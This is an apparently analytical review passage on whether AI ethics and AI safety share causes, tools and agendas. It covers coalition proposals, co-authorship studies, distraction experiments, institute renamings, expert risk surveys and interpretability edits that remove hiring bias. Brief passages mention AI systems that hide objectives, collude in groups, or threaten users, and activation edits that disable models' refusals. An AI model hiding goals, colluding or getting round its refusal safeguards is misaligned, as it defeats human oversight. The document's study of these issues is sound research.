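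- Companies whose AI affects people's rights or safety should disclose information such as training data, internal test results and how they manage risk.
- The law should make clear who is liable when AI causes harm.

| Proposal | On whose list | Claimed benefit for present harms | Claimed benefit for catastrophic risk | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear liability | Both | Compensation for harm from bias and misinformation | Companies make safety a priority | Unclear liability has held back cybersecurity |
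| Oversight of development and training data | Center for AI Safety | Less bias, and payment for copyrighted work | Fewer systems with the wrong goal, and slower research on capabilities | Argument only |
| Human oversight | Center for AI Safety | People correct biased or false output | People find and disable hazardous systems | Argument only, with the EU's draft law as a model |
| Public expertise | Arnold and Toner | Regulators can keep up with companies | The same | Agencies lack money and skilled staff |
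| Measurement science | Arnold and Toner | Better tests for existing dangers | Better tests for speculative dangers | Current tests are crude and easy to manipulate |
| Independent audits | Arnold and Toner | Outsiders check products and practices | The same | Accounting, aviation and product safety use them |
| Incident tracking | Arnold and Toner | Officials see where to act | Officials learn how stronger systems might fail | Aviation and cybersecurity have such systems |
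| Disclosure | Arnold and Toner | Officials learn more about products that affect people | Officials get early warnings | Companies know far more than policymakers |

Neither list cites a study that measured a fall in either kind of harm. Arnold and Toner have good evidence of need, but a shortage of skilled staff doesn't prove that hiring more would prevent discrimination or a disaster. Their comparisons with other industries are more useful, though AI auditors have far fewer established rules to check against than accountants do. Arnold and Toner themselves say that the methods for measuring AI would look rudimentary in any other science, so their proposal for audits depends heavily on their proposal for better measurement.

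### Common causes, common tools and political strength

Supporters of a shared agenda use three main arguments, and each depends on different facts.

One argument for a shared agenda is that present harms and catastrophic risks have the same causes. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) blame unreliable design and commercial pressure with little accountability. One hospital algorithm referred too few Black patients because it used past spending as a measure of need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. Brauner and Chan fear that the same pressures will lead companies to hand control of the economy and the military to systems that nobody can reliably direct. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly argued in The Boston Globe in 2023 that companies have incentives to put their own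 interests ahead of everyone else's.

Brauner and Chan also object to the concentration of power in private companies, which control the computing power and data and so decide which risks everyone else must accept. Brauner and Chan want democratic oversight of both resources, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects.

This argument works only if the shared causes account for much of both kinds of harm and the remedy acts on those causes. Brauner and Chan's own examples fit only partly. The Dutch tax authority used AI-based risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, but it had no competitors. Unreliable design also covers very different faults. Choosing a better measure of medical need would help correct the hospital algorithm, but it wouldn't reveal whether a more capable system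 was hiding its goals. The case for accountability is stronger. Both a tax office and an AI company have reason to be more careful if outsiders can inspect their work and penalize them for mistakes.

Another argument is that the two groups need the same tools. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because their training text contained both. But a shared tool helps both groups only if someone uses it against both kinds of harm. Auditors hired to test whether a company's model can help make a weapon won't discover that it ranks women's job applications lower unless they also test for that. Critch and Krueger's warning adds a further condition, that the tool must still work on more capable systems.

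The political argument for a shared agenda is that the two groups would have more influence together. By 2024, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI, but most had made little progress. Arnold and Toner think the feud between the groups helps technology lobbyists, who oppose both. They mention a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

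Stix and Maas support the political argument with historical cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists united against anti-ballistic missile systems. They kept to concrete goals, built links with American officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think they lost a chance to shape policy on the responsible development of their field as a result. These cases make the argument plausible, but a few selected examples can't show that unity caused the outcomes. The missile scientists' goal was also easier to agree on than a programme for all of AI, because they opposed only one kind of weapon.

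To be worthwhile, a coalition would have to achieve more than two separate campaigns would, and its provisions against both kinds of harm would have to survive negotiation. People who make the dilution argument expect sponsors to trade away the provisions against catastrophe. A researcher could test this by comparing state bills backed by both groups with bills backed by only one, and recording which provisions legislators removed.

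### A wider definition of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini go beyond joint projects and want a single field for all research that aims to prevent harm from AI. In their view, a good definition of AI safety should explain what existing research has in common and help to reduce harm. They think a definition limited to catastrophe does neither. Much of the field's technical work, such as making models resist hostile inputs, studies existing systems and isn't specific to any kind of harm. Under the narrow definition, two teams could run the same experiment on a current chatbot, and only the team that claimed a benefit for future systems would be doing safety research. Funders would also automatically give work on bias a lower priority, and officials would not consult the people who know most about it.

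They conclude that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, and that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also conclude that people who study deception by AI should learn from research on misinformation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety still leaves out part of AI ethics. If a bank explains why it refused an applicant a loan, the explanation may help the applicant understand or challenge the decision without preventing any future harm. They put work on such explanations largely outside AI safety, along with work on justice for people AI has already harmed. A safety team that absorbed an ethics team under this definition could therefore drop some of the ethics team's work.

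Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the common worry that the wide definition would give catastrophe less priority. They reply that projects to prevent catastrophe would lose only their automatic priority, and would still come first if they reduced harm the most. They suspect that these projects won't prove more valuable than other projects.

This reply does not resolve the disagreement over priority. Two funders could both accept the wide definition while one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the other at one in a million. If both choose projects on their merits, the first may spend everything on preventing catastrophe and the second nothing. A shared name would make it easy to overlook this difference until they had to divide a budget.

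Kasirzadeh sees it as an advantage that people within one field can disagree morally. They can agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits even if they never agree on the probability of extinction. In 2025 she proposed basic safeguards for AI that affects people's safety or rights, a confidential database of near misses, and interdisciplinary "safety science courts" that would audit models and check companies' claims. She also wanted public investment in free oversight tools, which would help smaller developers and regulators.

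One objection is that present-day fixes won't work on superintelligence. Kasirzadeh responds by pointing to aviation, where decades of learning from failures turned simple inspections into strict rules. The comparison is fair when people can still learn from a failure afterwards. If one failure could be catastrophic, engineers would need to know in advance which fixes will work on superintelligence, as Critch and Krueger warned.

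### Proposals since 2025

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both concerns in its name. Its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). A year later, IASEAI co-hosted a session on AI crises at a summit in New Delhi. AI Safety Asia (2026), a co-host, reports that the speakers discussed a deepfake that damages relations between countries, a cyberattack that spreads across borders, and an autonomous infrastructure system that operates in one country, is hosted in another and affects a third. Better contact between governments' technical experts could help in all three cases, which range from familiar kinds of harm to potential catastrophe.

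Another joint proposal came from people with very different expectations of AI. The *AI 2027* team, which published its scenario in April 2025, expects AI to transform the world within about a decade, possibly through superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. At a two-day workshop that CSET held in July 2025, members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published afterwards in the magazine Asterisk, lists eleven points of agreement.

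They agree that nobody has solved how to align AI with human values, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from autonomously controlling critical infrastructure. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They also think rapid, secret advances in AI capabilities by a company would be dangerous, whether or not they led to superintelligence.

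The statement is a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement, and it has the weakness that Stix and Maas described. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage AI even if alignment is imperfect. The *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. The two sides can support the same controls today and disagree later about whether to rely on them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team also rejects labelling some risks "speculative" and giving them less priority.

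But the agreement is mainly about the speed of AI progress and how to control advanced systems. It contains no specific proposals on discrimination or privacy. Audits that satisfied both teams could still miss a model's unequal treatment of patients.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a broader coalition, which includes the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute, which work on severe risks. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the supporters call for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm. These demands are specific enough to put in a bill. Predd, Baker and colleagues make a more general proposal in *Finding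 Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026). They argue that people need both a way of living with AI that preserves human agency and enough international stability to build that way of living. They aim to turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies.

### What has become law or practice

Governments have adopted parts of these proposals, often for only one kind of harm. California's SB 53 puts some of Arnold and Toner's ideas on disclosure and incident tracking into law, but mainly for catastrophic risk. It does not require a hospital to report that its scheduling program discriminates against some patients.

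The EU has adopted the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that requirement does not apply yet. The EU also uses voluntary codes of practice to help companies comply. A European official said in February 2026 that 27 companies had signed up, according to LatestLY's *AI Safety Connect Convenes 250 Global Leaders in New Delhi* (2026).

Britain and the United States have set up government institutes to study advanced AI, which adds to public expertise and could improve measurement. Bias researchers will benefit only if the institutes also study bias or develop methods that others can use to study it. In 2026, speakers at the New Delhi session that IASEAI co-hosted were still asking governments to insist on a credible liability system.

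## How far the two research fields overlap, and whether one draws attention from the other

Critics argue that concern about catastrophic AI risk crowds out attention to present harms. There is now good evidence on what researchers work on and what the public worries about, but much less on governments and funders.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship records to look for a divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, this search had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither field. This left 6,442 papers.

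One study scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics terms that were safety terms. Papers that scored 1 were pure safety, those that scored 0 were pure ethics, and the rest were mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. The study scored authors the same way, using all their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

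If two groups of similar size collaborated at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within one group. At 83.1%, the split looks deep, though some of it probably comes from the method. A paper that contains only one of the terms can't count as mixed. For example, a paper on explaining loan refusals to the people affected would count as pure safety if it used no term from the ethics list, because "explainability" is on the safety list.

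Authors also get their labels from co-written papers, so some of the agreement between co-authors is built in. A paper by eight people links 28 pairs of co-authors and counts towards the same label for all eight. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels, and found significantly more agreement in the real one. But shuffling also removes the built-in agreement, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from a real preference for one's own field.

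The overall figure of 83.1% also seems to take little account of people who work in both fields. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their field. These percentages produce exactly 83.1% overall if every author counts as either safety or ethics, but about half of the authors were mixed. The calculation apparently left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one field.

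Roytburg and Miller also state in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and 88.1% of these chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was 86.4%. This suggests that the whole network depends on a few prolific authors, for reasons that have very little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

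The share of researcher pairs connected within five steps is a better sign of how separate the fields are. It was 16.9% for pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But it was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. AI ethics is itself loosely connected, which makes the gap between the fields less surprising.

### How papers treat the other field

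Researchers can take each other's arguments seriously without writing papers together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the papers themselves. They scored 3,536 of the 3,555 papers in their sample (the other 19 had no full text online) on two scales from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and "integration" measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

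| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: the paper does not take up the other field's concerns | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: both sets of concerns appear side by side, but the paper avoids the disagreements | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging: the paper faces the disagreements and works on a shared problem | High | High | 59 |
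| Radical confrontation: the paper tries to discredit the other field | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper on training a robot arm without breaking it counts as disengaged if it doesn't discuss racial bias, even though the topic is irrelevant to it. Of the safety papers, 60% never refer to AI ethics, and 75% of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety. Most of these omissions are probably due to ordinary specialisation. Open hostility was rare, though ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%).

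The few papers that bridge the fields mostly discuss values. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. A typical one takes a method from AI safety, such as rewarding a model for the answers people prefer, and discusses whose preferences should count. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against deliberate attacks, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do. The fields therefore overlap mainly on what AI should value and hardly at all on the engineering of safeguards, where one field's fix can directly damage the other's.

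These numbers depend on scores assigned by a language model, GPT-6 Luna. To check the scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had classified as disengaged. Agreement was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

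The people checking the model then read its reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check, because the model had already influenced the checkers.

The sample of 100 is also small for finding bridging papers that the model missed. Even if the model classified all 100 correctly, its error rate could still be about 3%. Among more than 3,300 disengaged papers, that would be about 100 mistakes, more than the 59 bridging papers the study found. Bridging would still be rare, but the exact figure of 59 and any percentages calculated from it are unreliable.

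Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to sort the contents of the 163 papers in the rare modes into themes, without comparing the result with an independent human judgment. From these themes they draw five opportunities for joint work:

- The fields could agree on what a test of an AI system can prove. About three-quarters of the papers from each field raise this, and both fields complain that tests often don't measure what they claim to.
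- They could map how safeguards interfere with each other.
- Research on open-weight models could combine safety researchers' worries about misuse with ethics researchers' worries about who controls AI and who can afford it.
- Both could study groups of AI systems, which may collude or all fail at once even if each is safe alone. Only six of the papers touch on this.
- They could bring public oversight into the study of races between AI developers. Of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety, 13 discuss public oversight, but only 1 of the 21 from AI ethics does.

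Studying how safeguards interfere with each other would best show where measures against the two kinds of harm conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models made the models biased against marginalized groups, and that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They want systematic studies of such effects, including whom they harm. Those studies would need robustness researchers, who are missing from the 59 papers.

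Neither literature study shows that one field takes anything from the other. Even if every safety researcher ignored AI ethics, the ethics field could keep all its staff and funding.

### Whether warnings change what people worry about

The claim about distraction is easier to test on the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times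 so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

| Effect of reading about catastrophe | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (first experiment) | +0.25 |
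| Capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant (second experiment) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (second experiment) | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their significance levels for the large number of hypotheses they tested, since some results would otherwise look significant by chance. The headlines about catastrophe clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing one. If the headlines affected concern about immediate harms at all, they raised it more often than they lowered it.

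The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, as critics of catastrophe warnings would predict. Its adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was the largest, with 4,800 participants. This is weak evidence that the warnings distract people from immediate harms, but it is a reason not to say that the experiments found no sign of distraction.

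In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more capable of causing them. Those who read five headlines about extinction were still more worried about bias and job losses, so the headlines don't seem to have influenced them much.

But these were ratings, and the same person can rate both job losses and extinction 9 out of 10. A legislative committee with one free afternoon has to choose which risk gets a hearing. If the chair picks extinction because a famous scientist has agreed to testify, the hearing on hiring algorithms doesn't take place, even if every voter is as worried about discrimination as before.

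The control group read nothing, so the experiments compare a catastrophe story with no story. In a real newspaper, an article about extinction may take the place of one about welfare software, which readers then never see. The experiments also can't measure the effect of years of coverage, because participants read only five headlines in one sitting.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

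### Money and legislation

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps and ask for evidence at each. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that this distracts from present harms. Investment did grow along with the warnings, but Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the success of ChatGPT caused both. Even if the warnings had brought in money, critics would still have to show that it made present harms harder to address.

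Funding and legislation need to be examined in the same way. Researchers can roughly compare the periods before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, because concern about catastrophe became much more prominent that spring.

Funders of work on AI's present harms kept funding it after extinction risk entered the news. In 2021, the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave another $1.33 million over three years. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on efforts focused on AI's current harms.

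They might still have given more without the warnings. Foundations often settle grants months in advance, and ChatGPT had made everything about AI easier to fund. One organisation's grants are also weak evidence about a whole field. A proper test would need data on total spending by companies, governments and charities to address each kind of harm over several years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among the questions their study leaves open.

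Present harms stayed on the American policy agenda in 2023, which also counts against a simple claim that catastrophic risk distracted from them. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In the second half of the year, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and AI in elections, though introducing a bill takes far less political effort than passing one.

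Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers answered that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That division of labour would be sensible if those processes had enough staff and authority to deal with present harms, but the summit programme doesn't show whether they did.

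### How bias and fairness lost their place in 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, changed the name of the government's AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), he wrote that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech, which he said others were addressing.

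When the institute kept biological weapons on its agenda and dropped discrimination, it was choosing crime and security over bias. This is not a clear case of catastrophic risks crowding out present harms, because the favoured side included some harms that AI already causes. Kyle's list of security risks also covered fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team at the institute would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

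People also disagree about whether the institute gave anything up. A government spokesperson told UKTN (2025), a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, told The Independent that it had focused on security from the start. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw a loss. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had previously committed to tackling a range of harms through the institute, and that these might now go unaddressed.

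If the officials are right, hardly any staff can have stopped working on bias in 2025. Any crowding out would have happened earlier, when the government designed a well-funded institute around the dangers of frontier models. Records of how many people worked on bias at the institute before and after February 2025, and at the bodies that Kyle said were handling it, would do much to show whether crowding out occurred.

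In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent a new agreement to outside scientists who worked with its AI Safety Institute. According to Smith (2025), who draws on a report by Wired, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. In the previous agreement, NIST had encouraged the scientists to look for discrimination in models' output, but it now told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

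The term "AI safety" was dropped at the same time as fairness, which suggests that people worried about catastrophe had not pushed fairness out. A month earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that threatened layoffs could gut the Safety Institute. The government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that in May 2026 the government also removed "Safety" from the name of NIST's consortium of outside organisations.

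The political explanation fits the American changes much better. President Trump signed an order in January 2025 calling for AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and NIST's new agreement later used similar language. The trade publication Biometric Update attributes the agreement to the administration's change of policy. NIST cites a 2025 executive order and Trump's AI Action Plan as grounds for reorganising the consortium.

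Some work on bias seems to have continued under the new name. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) lists a group on "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" among the consortium's task groups, next to one on chemical and biological security. The group's title doesn't show how many people are in it or whether they study race and sex discrimination, so the change of wording in 2025 may have reduced fairness research a lot or only a little.

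Politics probably mattered in Britain too. Fortune notes that the renaming came within days of a summit in Paris where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI, and where the US and Britain declined to sign a declaration on responsible development. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle tied the change to economic growth and national security. Still, advocates of catastrophic-risk mitigation may also have contributed. They had helped argue for treating AI as a security problem, and a government that wanted to drop bias as a focus could use that argument without sharing their concerns.

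Researchers concerned about discrimination and those concerned about losing control of AI both lost official support from the US federal government. Crowding out does not explain this loss, since reducing support for one field would not have restored it for the other.

### How experts rate both kinds of risk on one scale

Anyone dividing a budget would like to know the relative size of the risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers.

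The experts rated possible harm over the next five years from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They judged each risk twice, first assuming that governments and organisations carried on as they were, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it.

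The experts on average gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed, and concentration of power an 18% chance. With mitigation, these estimates fell to 12% and 11%. Inequality and unemployment were also at 11% with mitigation, so the experts rated a social harm almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as a standard example of catastrophic misuse. These differences are too small to support a ranking, because the 95% confidence intervals overlapped even without mitigation, at about 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12% to 25% for concentration of power.

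Experts expected mitigation to reduce the severity of all 24 risks, but they still gave each one at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between developers dropped especially far, from 17% to 7%. One participant thought concentration of power would be harder to reduce, because the companies that build AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

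These numbers are expert judgments, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. The shared scale also counts very different harms as catastrophic, such as a wave of layoffs that could cost $100 billion without killing anyone and an engineered disease that could kill a million people. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different people may have rated inequality and weapons. When asked to name their top three concerns from the whole list, their choices varied widely. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose concentration of power, which came second.

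Saeri and colleagues deliberately limited the mitigation scenario to a single sentence to avoid steering the answers. One expert may have imagined screening of synthetic DNA orders, and another retraining for people who lose their jobs. Both risks fell on average, but that doesn't mean any one measure would lower both. To look for a synergy, researchers would have to name a measure, such as compulsory audits, and ask the same experts how much it alone would change each risk.

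## Interpretability for finding both bias and hidden objectives

Interpretability seems a good candidate for a synergy because examining the inside of a model might reveal bias or hidden objectives that don't appear in what it writes. A hiring program may score women lower and give a legitimate-sounding reason each time. A more capable system may pursue a hidden objective, an unstated goal that ordinary testing may miss. Researchers have tried interpretability on both problems, and so far it has worked better on bias.

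### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, has 48. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations change with the input, whereas the model's weights stay the same once training ends.

A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of all the model's activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because it contributes to many concepts at once. To find a direction for gender, a researcher can give the model many descriptions of men and many of women, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The position of a new set of activations along that direction is its projection. If descriptions of men have high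 projections and descriptions of women have low ones, the model probably represents a resume with a high projection as a man's.

With this method, the researcher has to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder can turn up concepts that nobody chose. It is a small, separate network that converts the activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Almost all the features are zero for any one token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give a common version of the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

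‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt activations and z is the list of features. The squared term measures the error in rebuilding x. The other term adds up the sizes of the features, which pushes the network to use only a few of them, and λ sets the strength of that push.

Any one sentence involves only a few concepts, so a feature often matches a single concept, such as the Byzantine Empire or the symptoms of meningitis. Researchers then use another language model to suggest a label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

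### Removing bias from hiring decisions

The best evidence that interpretability can reduce a present harm comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied the names on 111 resumes of IT workers, so that the same resume seemed to come from a Black or white man or woman. They asked language models whether to interview each candidate, and included one of four warnings against discrimination in every prompt.

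The warnings worked in short, simple prompts, where four open-weight models had gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some prompts they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps returned, reaching up to 12 points. For the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture.

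Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same size after it was deleted. Other possible causes remain, such as post-training. A gap in this direction is still discrimination, because some applicants lose an interview over their race or sex.

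Hiding the names wouldn't have solved the problem. When Karvonen and Marks removed them and added membership in a college alumni group, the models favored alumni of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory.

Reading the models' reasons didn't help either. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a factor. They looked especially closely at 63 resumes for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning didn't mention race or gender for any of them.

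They therefore changed the activations directly, using a method called affine concept editing. They found the directions for race and gender in a separate set of short, invented scenarios, which made the resumes a fair test of whether the directions work elsewhere. For each attribute and each layer, let r₊ and r₋ be the average activations of the two groups, and let σ be the standard deviation of each activation, a measure of how much it varies. The calculation has three steps:

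- The direction is u = d ÷ ‖d‖, where d = (r₊ − r₋) ÷ (σ + 0.0001). Dividing by σ stops the most variable activations from dominating, and dividing by ‖d‖ gives the direction a length of 1.
- The midpoint is b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u), halfway between the projections of the two group averages.
- The edit replaces any activations v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, which moves their projection to the midpoint.

Suppose the average for men projects to 3.0 and the average for women to 1.0, so the midpoint is 2.0. If a candidate's activations project to 2.8, the edit subtracts 0.8 times the direction. If another candidate's project to 1.3, it adds 0.7 times the direction. Both candidates now project to 2.0, so the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them. The edit doesn't change anything at right angles to the direction, which may include most of what the model represents about their experience.

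Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every token at every layer. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. The edit also worked on the resumes with college affiliations, although the researchers had found the directions using explicit signs of race and gender.

Moving projections to the midpoint slightly lowered most models' scores on MMLU, a standard exam-style test of general knowledge. Mistral Small 24B lost 0.10 points, Gemma 2 27B lost 0.48, and Gemma 3 27B lost 1.11. Gemma 3 12B lost the most, falling 3.71 points from 73.19% to 69.48%. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. In early trials, setting the projections to zero instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

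This is strong evidence of a benefit in a laboratory test, but not yet in real hiring. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description. They edited only open-weight models, because the method requires access to a model's activations. An employer who rents a commercial model would have to ask the developer to make the edit. Editing a model's internals can also weaken its safeguards, since researchers have used similar methods to stop models from refusing requests.

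### When the inside and the outside disagree

An edit can succeed inside a model and still make its outputs less fair. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend ten books, films or games, using pairs of prompts that differed only in a stated detail, such as whether the user was a man or a woman. For each pair, they measured how far the model's activations differed and how far the two lists differed, scoring the lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

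Removing the gender direction from the five most gender-sensitive layers of Qwen3-32B reduced the internal difference for film recommendations to about an eighth of its original size. But the difference between the lists rose from 0.359 to 0.764. It also rose in both tests on a smaller Qwen model.

This doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks, who moved activations to a midpoint at every layer and measured yes-or-no decisions. Lu and colleagues used a cruder edit on fewer layers and measured ranked lists, which can change in many more ways than a yes-or-no decision. Together, the results show that developers have to retest a model's outputs after editing it.

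A model can also give equal outputs while treating two groups differently internally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, studied mortgage decisions in a preliminary paper, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They made 1,500 pairs of applications that matched on income, credit score and other financial details, except that one application in each pair had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. Gemma 3 12B approved both groups at the same rate, but the difference between its average activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end.

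To test whether the difference could affect the decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations. At the sensitive middle layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions. It worked much better in one racial direction than in the other, and the direction that worked in Gemma was the opposite of the one that worked in a Qwen model.

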